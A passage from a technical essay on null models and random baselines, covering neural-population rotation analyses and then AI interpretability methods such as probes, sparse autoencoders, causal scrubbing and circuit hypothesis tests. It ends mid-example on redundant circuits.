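The shuffle used by Michaels and colleagues moves whole time courses, so a neuron that fires late still fires late in every surrogate. Tensor maximum entropy does not keep this order. It makes the covariance between neuron A now and neuron B 50 milliseconds later equal the covariance between B now and A 50 milliseconds later, so neither neuron consistently leads. A fixed firing order could therefore help a recording score higher than maximum-entropy surrogates. The shuffle is the better test of Lebedev's explanation, and the monkey data passed it. jPCA did find rotations in the matched surrogates of the tuned neurons, which counts against Lebedev and colleagues' suspicion that such permutations just make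 jPCA fail. Lebedev and colleagues did not apply this test to their own sequence with varying start times, which might also pass because a shared delay is a coordinated difference between conditions.

Later work has also examined what produces rotations and how researchers interpret them. Kuzmina and colleagues found that a travelling wave, in which activity passes from neuron to neuron, is sufficient for rotation in a single condition. Whether all conditions rotate together depends mostly on how the variation between conditions compares with the variation within them. They also point out that researchers have interpreted the results loosely. Some explained the absence of rotations in one motor area by its role in keeping track of context, while others gave much the same explanation for their presence in an area that processes speech.

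In *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified a rotating pattern of brain activity in resting mice and then gave a cue at random times. The phase of the rotation when the cue arrived predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever. This is better evidence that the rotation matters than a good fit to a circle, because the experimenters randomised the cue's timing and measured behaviour separately from the neural activity. The phase could still be a marker of something else, such as alertness, that affects the response.

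### Testing against a rival model

A covariance-matched null can show that covariances alone do not explain a pattern, but it does not show what else is needed. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* counts Elsayed and Cunningham's null among the strongest in the field but still calls it a strawman that is too easy to beat. Rubinov wants researchers to test a new hypothesis against a benchmark model that includes all the important established features of the system and is otherwise random.

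Rubinov illustrates the difference with an invented brain network and a made-up feature, a "controllable core" of regions that need little stimulation to activate. The network scored 3.02 on this feature. Surrogates that kept only each region's number of connections had a median score of 2.72, and the test rejected them with p < 0.01. Surrogates that also kept the network's clusters had a median of 3.00, and p rose to 0.36. The core was a consequence of connection counts and clusters that researchers already knew about, but the first test had left out the clusters. In Rubinov's survey of published network studies, 56% contained at least one test with this kind of flaw.

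The advice is hard to follow where no benchmark exists, and Rubinov acknowledges that much of systems neuroscience lacks one. In the motor cortex, for example, the two sides disagree about what the neurons do. Researchers can still simulate each rival account and analyze it in the same way as the data, as Michaels and colleagues did. Their simulation of tuned neurons with delays was a far more informative comparison than a plain shuffle, because some neuroscientists believed the explanation it represented.

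*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* compares representational and dynamical models without looking for rotations. It tests whether a recording is simpler (has fewer degrees of freedom) across neurons or across conditions. In idealised linear models, responses that reflect outside variables are simpler across neurons, while responses that reflect the population's own dynamics are simpler across conditions. Every recording from the primary visual cortex was simpler across neurons, and every recording from the primary motor cortex was simpler across conditions. Among existing models of the motor cortex, only the dynamical ones matched the data. This is evidence against those representational models, but a better one might fit too.

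*Randomness with constraints* describes a deliberately simple rival model, in which networks have random connections and balanced excitation and inhibition. Without any tuning, these networks reproduce the selectivity of single cells and the patterns of correlation in the mouse cortex. Such selectivity and correlations are therefore poor evidence for a specially wired circuit.

Comparing models in this way still depends on how well the analysis can tell mechanisms apart. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes trying the tools on trained artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit and test an explanation by intervening. This is useful because a tool can work even when its assumptions about the units are false. In the network that Michaels and colleagues trained, a standard decoder recovered the direction of the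 reach very accurately. The decoder assumes that each unit has a fixed preferred direction, but the units' preferred directions changed rapidly during the movement.

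## Probes and sparse autoencoders tested against random networks and random features

The dead salmon that Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned in 2009 seemed to respond to photographs of people only because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. A hypothetical analysis that tested 50,000 small volumes of pure noise at a significance threshold of 0.001 would produce about 50 false positives. Correcting for the number of tests would remove nearly all of them.

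*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake in a neural network. Méloux and colleagues replaced all the trained weights in BERT, a 2018 language model, with random ones and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then correlated the principal components of each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons and did not expect such weak correlations to survive it.

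They also trained a probe on each layer of the random network, and it predicted sentiment better than guessing. Correcting for multiple tests would not rule out this result, because the relationship between the activations and sentiment is real. Even a random network represents the word "awful" in much the same way each time it occurs, so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn that this pattern goes with negative reviews, although the network itself has learned nothing. A null for a claim about what a network has learned should therefore use the same text and remove only the effects of the network's training.

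### Three probing experiments

Méloux and colleagues built a null distribution by randomising a network's weights 100 times and training a new probe on each version. The test statistic was the probe's score on held-out data. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

| Property | Network | What they randomised | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
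| Sentiment of a film review | BERT | All weights | None |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | All weights | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | The layers, but not the embeddings | Final layers |

On sentiment, every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The probe saw only the average of the vectors in each text, and a rough record of which words occur is often enough to tell a good review from a bad one, so a trained network has little room to do better. BERT's advantage over the random networks also tended to grow in the later layers. Reviews whose individual words are misleading, such as "not bad at all", might separate the trained network from the random ones more clearly.

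Word identity is an even better guide to part of speech, because most words are nearly always the same part of speech. The usual baseline, which always guesses the most common part of speech, doesn't account for this. When the comparison was with random networks instead, the effects were much smaller and only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but random layers preserve a similar amount.

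For the places, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. These alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). Passing them through random layers reduced the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the random ones, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode spatial information beyond what its embeddings contain.

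The figure of 25 standard deviations is a poor guide to the size of the difference. Random versions that closely resemble one another have a tiny standard deviation, as with the surrogate time series that Räth and Monetti examined, and Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. The null is also too easy to beat to support their conclusion, because random layers damage the information in the embeddings. A network whose layers passed the embeddings along intact would score about 0.45 and beat the random layers without computing anything about space. Showing that the trained layers add spatial information also requires comparing them with the raw embeddings.

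### What each null can rule out

Random weights are only one of several nulls for a probe.

| Null | Keeps | Destroys | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the texts | The link between texts and labels | Luck |
| Control task | The trained network, and one fixed label per word | Any meaning in the labels | The probe memorised the words |
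| All weights random | The architecture and the identity of each word | Everything the network learned | The probe worked out the answer from the words |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The architecture and the trained embeddings | Whatever the trained layers compute | The answer was in the embeddings and survived arbitrary layers |
| Random rotation of the activations | Everything a linear probe can read | The role of individual neurons | Any other set of axes would do as well |

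John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 because they worried that a flexible probe might learn the task by itself. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. The labels were invented after the network was trained, so a high score shows that the probe can memorise words. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes that do much better on the real task than on the control task. An ordinary label shuffle would not reveal this memorisation, because it gives the same word different labels in different places.

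Whether a null is informative depends on the statistic. A rotation, for example, is a sensible null only for claims about individual neurons, because it mixes them together. A standard linear probe gets the same score after a rotation, because training rotates its weights to match. Every surrogate then ties with the real data and p = 1, as in the reaction-time example where all the men were young and all the women old.

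Méloux and colleagues call tests against random networks a low bar, partly because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to label, so sparse autoencoders are used to look for features without labels. The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and using only a few features at a time. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to recover those directions.

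1. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, z = f(W₁x + b₁), where the function f sets most of them to zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation: x̂ = W₂z + b₂. The columns of W₂ are the directions.
3. Training adjusts both parts to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few features active.

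An autoencoder might represent an activation of 2,304 numbers using 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers evaluate autoencoders with indirect scores.

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.
- For automated interpretability, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature.
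- Sparse probing measures how well one feature, or a handful, can predict a concept such as a person's profession.
- Causal editing swaps features between inputs to change one fact and leave others alone. A good edit moves Paris to Japan, but people in Paris still speak French.

A random baseline for these scores can come from randomising the language model or from randomising the autoencoder. The two test different claims.

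### Randomising the model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several random versions of each model. One had the weights from before training. Two others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the token embeddings. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, so a token had a different vector every time it occurred.

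The autoencoders for random and trained models got similar interpretability scores in many settings, especially in the larger models, while the noise control scored near chance. Neither the random models nor the noise control can model language, but only the random models represent each word consistently, so consistent word vectors are probably enough for a high score. On some measures, the versions with rescaled random weights resembled the trained model more than the untrained version did, which suggests that the size of the weights is nuisance structure that a good null should preserve.

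Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract. In the random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. This measure distinguishes the trained models from the random ones, which the average interpretability score often fails to do with the same null.

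Researchers who work with autoencoders replied with much the same point in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They blamed the scoring method, because features that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe and a random model can score well with them. One noted that Anthropic had run the same control in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Its researchers found many features for single tokens such as "file" and "nature", but could not find sensible interpretations for the rest.

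This is a good defence of autoencoders but not of the score. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to one blaming the metrics. They also mention an earlier chess study that found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language differs because rare words already correspond to rare concepts, so even a random network receives inputs with a sparse, meaningful structure. In their simulations, random networks preserved such structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

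Another way to separate the two is to retrain the autoencoder and see whether the same features return. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of a feature there was at least 0.7. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) About 45% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 8% in at most 5%. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, features could still get high interpretability scores, but they did not reproduce.

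Chance matches are unlikely to explain the stable features. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and among 16,384 random directions, the number of features in each autoencoder, the best match for a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14. Chance may be harder to rule out under other conditions, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every stability score against a null of random directions. When training uses too little compute, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the agreement between seeds is still within 1.5% of that null.

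However, a feature that fails to reappear in another run is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, but each run divided that region differently. Reproducibility is therefore good evidence that a feature reflects something in the trained network, but a failure to reproduce is weaker evidence that the feature does not.

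### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used three baselines that randomise parts of the autoencoder and leave the language model unchanged. These test whether the scores depend on the autoencoder having learned good features, not whether the model contains anything worth finding.

- In the Frozen Decoder, the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
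- In the Frozen Encoder, the vectors that determine what activates each feature are random and never change. The activation thresholds and the decoder still learn.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each feature direction starts at random and can learn, but its cosine similarity with its starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, while the one for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder. The full results for one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B show how the baselines differ.

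| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Frozen Decoder in this table used random directions with the same covariance as the real activations, so it is a covariance-matched null like those used for neural populations. Directions spread evenly in space explained only 0.43 of the variance, but their probing score of 0.67 was almost as high as the Frozen Decoder's.

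Saying that the frozen autoencoders match the trained ones overstates these results. Korznikov and colleagues compared five frozen versions with the fully trained version for two types of autoencoder at three layers, using three random seeds each. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of the other differences may also be real, because three seeds give little statistical power.

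Several of the editing comparisons could hardly have shown a difference. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or 0.5 overall. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In the language model Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder had an explained variance of zero and did no better than guessing at probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained one scored only 0.527. The near-ties at these layers show that editing barely worked for any version, so only layer 12 provides a useful test.

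### Is a nearly frozen feature a null?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the baseline that comes closest to the trained autoencoder on interpretability and editing, but it can learn a good deal. Let r be a feature's random starting direction, with length 1. At the limit of the constraint, the feature's final direction is

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is a direction at right angles to r that training is free to choose. (The lengths satisfy 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.) The feature has then turned by 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.02. A Soft-Frozen feature can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction the model really uses, which is nearly 30 times as large.

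Korznikov and colleagues argue that alignment with true features is practically impossible under this constraint. They calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given true direction is within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points. But this is the chance that a feature could match the direction exactly, and a feature can partly align with a direction without starting unusually close to it. The random part of the feature will also be nearly at right angles to most directions the model uses, so it may do little harm.

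Their own tests with tighter constraints allow a check. If the learned part matters, scores should fall as it shrinks.

| Minimum cosine with the starting direction | Greatest length of the learned part | Explained variance | Causal editing | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 | 0.659 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.639 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 | 0.637 |
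| 1 (Frozen Decoder, evenly spread directions) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 | 0.669 |

Explained variance and editing scores both fall, and they fall most when the learned part is removed entirely. The smaller drops in editing score are within the variation between seeds, but the Frozen Decoder scores significantly below the fully trained autoencoder's 0.720. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is therefore better understood as a handicapped autoencoder than as a null model. Its success shows that features can be useful for editing without pointing in exactly the right direction, but it does not show that random features edit as well as learned ones.

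The sparse probing score hardly changes in the table because it does not use the decoder. Like the automated interpretability score, it depends only on when and how strongly features are active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, although the frozen decoder directions influence what it learns. For a claim about what activates a feature, the Frozen Encoder is the relevant null.

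The trained autoencoder beats that null, scoring 0.72 against 0.64 on probing with one feature and 0.85 against 0.73 with five. Its interpretability scores averaged 0.90, whereas only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues still have a point about probing, because random features achieve about 60% of the trained autoencoder's margin over guessing (0.5). With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will happen to line up with almost any concept present in the activations. A probing score reported without this baseline makes the autoencoder look much better than it is.

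### Planted features and the exception of TopK

Researchers know the true features in artificial data, unlike in a language model. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders the correct numbers of total and active features, then counted a true feature as recovered if some learned feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

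| Autoencoder | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

The three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance in the first test and 71% in the second. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 equally common features. A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. When some features were rarer, all four types found mainly the most common ones.

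TopK keeps a fixed number of features active for every data point, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also recovered features best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, but on real activations its frozen versions again scored close to the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success is an artefact of the simple artificial data.

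That conclusion doesn't follow, because the reliability of the scores on real activations is in doubt. If those scores don't distinguish good features from random ones, frozen baselines would score close to a TopK autoencoder even if it had recovered every true feature. The results are equally consistent with TopK failing on real activations and with TopK succeeding without the scores reflecting it.

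### Checking the scores themselves

David Chanin, who helped to build SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also examined the scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The paper cites Korznikov and colleagues' result and does not dispute it. To measure the noise in each score, Chanin ran every test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

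The smallest reliable difference in automated interpretability was 0.016. Korznikov and colleagues' trained and Soft-Frozen autoencoders differ by 0.03, so that gap is probably real, though small. For sparse probing with one feature, the smallest reliable difference was 0.035, slightly more than the gap of 0.03 between the trained autoencoder and the Frozen Decoder. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because they come from a different autoencoder and leave out the variation between training runs, which for editing was much larger than the noise in the test itself.

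Chanin also tested the scores on artificial data, using 35 trained autoencoders and a "perfect oracle" built to contain the true features. The oracle is the opposite of a null model, and any sound score should rank it first. One SAEBench score, which measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, ranked it below 11 of the trained autoencoders. If a frozen baseline matched a trained autoencoder on that score, we would learn nothing about the autoencoder.

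Sparse probing did better. Its scores generally rose with the quality of the features, but they soon neared their maximum. With 16 features per probe, almost every trained autoencoder detected single true features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable score Chanin examined, but it still separated similar autoencoders poorly.

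Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in automated interpretability scores. Researchers therefore have to score a random baseline with exactly the same procedure as the trained autoencoder, and cannot substitute a baseline score from another paper.

Learned features can clearly beat random ones on a more demanding statistic. *SAE-Audit* (2026) applied an autoencoder to descriptions of clinical trials and, for each of many attributes, picked the single feature that best detected it in half of the trials. It then scored that feature on the other half, so a feature that fitted the first half by luck gained no advantage. The score was F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

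| Source of the feature | Average F1 | Attributes with F1 above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.399 | 58 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 19 |
| Individual neurons | 0.137 | 5 |

The advantage largely disappeared when a probe could combine many features. In predicting whether a trial would be completed, the autoencoder's features were only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than random directions, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.9. In predicting the number of participants, they beat a set of 107 random directions but not the full set of 408. Random directions can therefore carry as much information as learned features when a probe combines enough of them, but a single learned feature is much more likely than a single random direction to correspond to something a person can name.

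## Swapping activations between inputs to test a proposed circuit

A probe or a sparse autoencoder can find information in a model without showing which parts use it. To explain how a model produces an answer, researchers often propose a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. For example, GPT-2 continues "Mary and John went out, and John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and researchers have attributed this to a particular set of attention heads. Proposing a circuit also means claiming that the rest of the model does not matter for the behaviour. If that is true, replacing the activations outside the circuit should leave the behaviour intact.

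### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this idea by shuffling activations inside the network. It swaps them between inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, then checks whether the network still performs well.

Suppose a network receives three digits and should answer "true" if either of the first two is above 3. A researcher proposes that component A checks the first digit, B checks the second, and D combines the results. In this proposal, component C and the third digit play no part.

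1. Draw an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and note the correct answer, "true".
2. Under the hypothesis, D has the same value for every input whose answer is "true". Pick another one, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. This new input has a high first digit and a low second digit. Take A's activation from a run with any high first digit, such as (6, 2, 1), and B's from a run with any low second digit, such as (1, 3, 9). Fill in the digits that should not matter to A or B at random.
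4. Take C's activation from a run on any input at all.
5. Let D and the output work from these activations, and compare the result with the answer from step 1.
6. Repeat many times and average the loss, a measure of the network's error.

This resembles the shuffle in the reaction-time example that swapped labels only among people of the same age. But here the researcher hopes the shuffle will make no difference, because the circuit hypothesis is the null hypothesis. A test with little power therefore favours the claim.

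### Percentage of loss recovered

Researchers usually report the result as

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model) × 100%.

L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers among the inputs. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%. A score of 0% means the scrubbed network does no better than if its answers were unrelated to the inputs.

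Suppose the hypothesis is that A alone decides the digit network's answer and B does not matter. The test then replaces B's activation with its activation on a random input. If all digits from 0 to 9 are equally likely and the intact network makes no mistakes, the scrubbed network is wrong 19.2% of the time. Shuffled answers are wrong 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 26.9% of the time, because 84% of inputs have the answer "true". The scrubbed network recovers (26.9 − 19.2)/26.9, or 29%, of the gap between shuffled answers and the intact network.

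Shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat. Always answering "true" would be wrong only 16% of the time, which counts as 40% recovered.

Redwood Research studied a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks the nesting depth. When the researchers swapped activations wherever this hypothesis allowed, the network recovered 93% of the loss. Adding claims about how the heads obtain their information permitted more swaps, and the score fell to 72%. The loss was then 1.22, worse than the 0.573 (87% recovered) that a network would get by giving every string the same well-chosen probability. The researchers argued that the network remains very confident after the swaps, so its mistakes add a lot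 to the loss, and that recalibrating its confidence would probably make it much better than a constant guess.

The score also doesn't reliably show which details of a proposed circuit are right. A version that left out the check for an opening bracket still scored 88%, because strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets usually pass both checks or fail for another reason. In another experiment, drawing parts of one activation from separate inputs raised the score from 77% to 84%, even though this tested a more specific claim. The researchers thought the improvement was unjustified, because mixing the parts had only diluted misleading signals.

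Scrubbing was more useful for comparing hypotheses about induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. A simple hypothesis about which heads in a two-layer model were responsible recovered only 35% of the loss, and allowing information to flow through more paths raised this to 86%. But one of the researchers later wrote "I don't really know what those numbers mean" about such percentages.

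### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on artificial networks whose workings were known. One network added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. Reversing the first two digits in the proposed order did not change the loss, as expected, and the loss generally rose as the proposed order became more wrong. But the method accepted some false hypotheses because swapping activations improved the answers to some inputs and worsened others, leaving the average loss unchanged.

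For example, suppose that A in the digit network really checks whether the first digit is above 5, not above 3. The network then wrongly answers "false" when the first digit is 4 or 5 and the second is low, which is 8% of the time. Scrubbing under the original hypothesis treats all first digits from 4 to 9 as interchangeable. This corrects some mistakes and introduces others, but the error rate is still exactly 8%, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

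A correct hypothesis permits only harmless swaps, so choosing the most damaging permitted swap would expose the flaw in this one. Taking A's activation from an input with a first digit of 4 whenever the hypothesis allowed it would raise the error rate to 24%.

When a hypothesis treats part of the network as a single step, scrubbing also cannot distinguish between different ways that part could compute the same result. For example, a network might compare x with y directly or compare 1/x with 1/y. To tell these apart, the researcher has to make a claim about the intermediate values.

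### What to put in place of an activation

Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones the network produced on other inputs. Many experiments instead use zero, the component's average activation, or Gaussian noise, and the choice of replacement can determine the result.

A component might output 11 for a plural subject and 9 for a singular one, with later layers subtracting 10 and using the sign of the result. Setting the component's output to zero makes that result −10, ten times its normal size, which may harm the model's output even on a task where it doesn't matter whether the subject is singular or plural. Using the average output, 10, makes the result 0, which never normally occurs. Using the activation from a random input gives 9 or 11, which are both normal values, but the value is unrelated to the current sentence.

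| Replacement | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing about the activation | Its information, usual size and variation |
| Average | The average value | All variation between inputs |
| Activation from a random input | The component's normal range of values | Its link to the current input and to other components |
| Activation from an equivalent input | Also the information named in the hypothesis | Everything else about the current input |
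| Activation from an altered prompt | Whatever the two prompts share | The altered detail |

A bad replacement can also hide a component's importance. Gaussian noise may have no effect if the activation is much larger than the noise. Zeroing a component might switch on a normally inactive backup, making the original look useless. A resampled activation keeps the original component active but makes it carry the wrong information, so the backup may not respond.

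Resampling only partly avoids the problem, because activations that are each normal may form a combination that the network never produces. Damage after resampling can therefore result from that unusual combination, so it is worth checking whether the result holds with a different replacement.

### Random directions in GPT-2

Researchers also test whether a direction matters by pushing an activation along it and measuring how much the output changes. The usual null is a push of the same length in a random direction. The simplest way to draw that direction is isotropically, so that all directions are equally likely, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

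Suppose that 10 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's smallest version contain 90% of the variance. On average, only 10/768, or 1.3%, of the squared length of an isotropic push lies in those 10 dimensions. For a push with the covariance of real activations, the share is about 90%. If the model responds mainly to those dimensions, almost any realistic direction will beat the isotropic null, whether or not it means anything. Matching the covariance removes this advantage, as in the surrogates for neural recordings. (Fitting a direction to scrambled labels gives a stricter null still, because it also reproduces the search that found the real direction.)

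Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, already knew that isotropic directions were a poor baseline. They moved GPT-2's activations either towards an activation from another text or towards a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The model's predictions changed after a smaller movement when the target was a real activation. They suggested that the model suppresses small amounts of noise spread over many features, while moving towards a real activation concentrates the change in fewer features.

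But their null had another flaw. Moving a fraction α of the way from the original activation x to a target t gives (1 − α)x + αt, which removes part of x as well as adding part of t. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by using the difference between two other activations as the real direction, and the difference between two random points of matching covariance as the random one. The real and random directions then had nearly the same effect. It is not clear why the flaw had favoured the real directions, since both kinds had subtracted x in the original experiment. Heimersheim nevertheless added a note to the first report expressing less confidence in the result.

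The covariance-matched baseline also changed a finding about sparse autoencoders. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic direction, which suggested that the reconstruction errors were unusually harmful. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this gap, but found that covariance-matched directions generally changed predictions about as much as the errors did, although this varied between layers. Moving activations along the autoencoders' own feature directions always changed predictions more than moving them in isotropic directions, but it changed them more than covariance-matched directions only for some autoencoders.

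The first report also found that the same random push affected GPT-2 less when applied to a real activation than to a random point, as if real activations sat on a plateau. This result does not depend on the disputed comparison. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations assembled from autoencoder features lacked these plateaus, even when they imitated some statistics of real activations. Real activations therefore have some structure that these imitations miss.

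### Statistical tests with random circuits

The corresponding null for a whole circuit is a random set of connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) builds tests around this idea and applies them to six known circuits. Two are synthetic, with the algorithm compiled into the network, and four come from trained models. It begins with three strict tests.

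- Equivalence: on any given input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining network's performance is unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters. As a null, the researchers added a random path to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from that path.

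| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Predicting a variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identifying the indirect object (Mary and John) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The year circuit could lose about 50% of its connections, and the indirect-object circuit about 20%, without a drop in faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is less informative than failing them, because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant difference or dependence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real fault.

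They also used two more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones. At their thresholds, a circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass. The indirect-object and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's connections. The other two beat random circuits containing 30%. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, even though they fail most of the strict tests.

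Removing each of the four circuits also did more damage than removing a random set of equal size from the rest of the model. However, removing the indirect-object or year circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement activations came from an altered prompt rather than being set to zero. This may be because replacing everything makes the model answer the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes two prompts in a way the model never encounters. The amount of damage is therefore an unreliable measure of a circuit's importance.

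Random circuits also show what score to expect by chance. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 for faithfulness on two multiple-choice benchmarks, rather than 0, so a circuit that scores 0.2 there may have captured nothing.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used a more conservative null in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They searched the language model Pythia-410M for attention heads that responded to how often two letters appeared in a prompt. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Zeroing eight heads chosen with the letter prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Zeroing eight random heads, matched to the chosen heads by layer, lowered it by 0.8 points.

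The matched null rules out the explanation that losing any eight heads from those layers would do the same damage, and testing on a new task rules out a chance fit to the letter prompts. But both tasks used yes-or-no answers, so the heads might help the model say "yes" or "no" rather than weigh evidence. A better null for that explanation would be heads that matter equally for unrelated yes-or-no questions. Li and colleagues also found that heads chosen for one ordering of the letters sometimes failed to transfer the effect under another ordering.

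### Two pathways, three circuits

A circuit that beats every random alternative may not be the only one that does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B, so Y always equals X.

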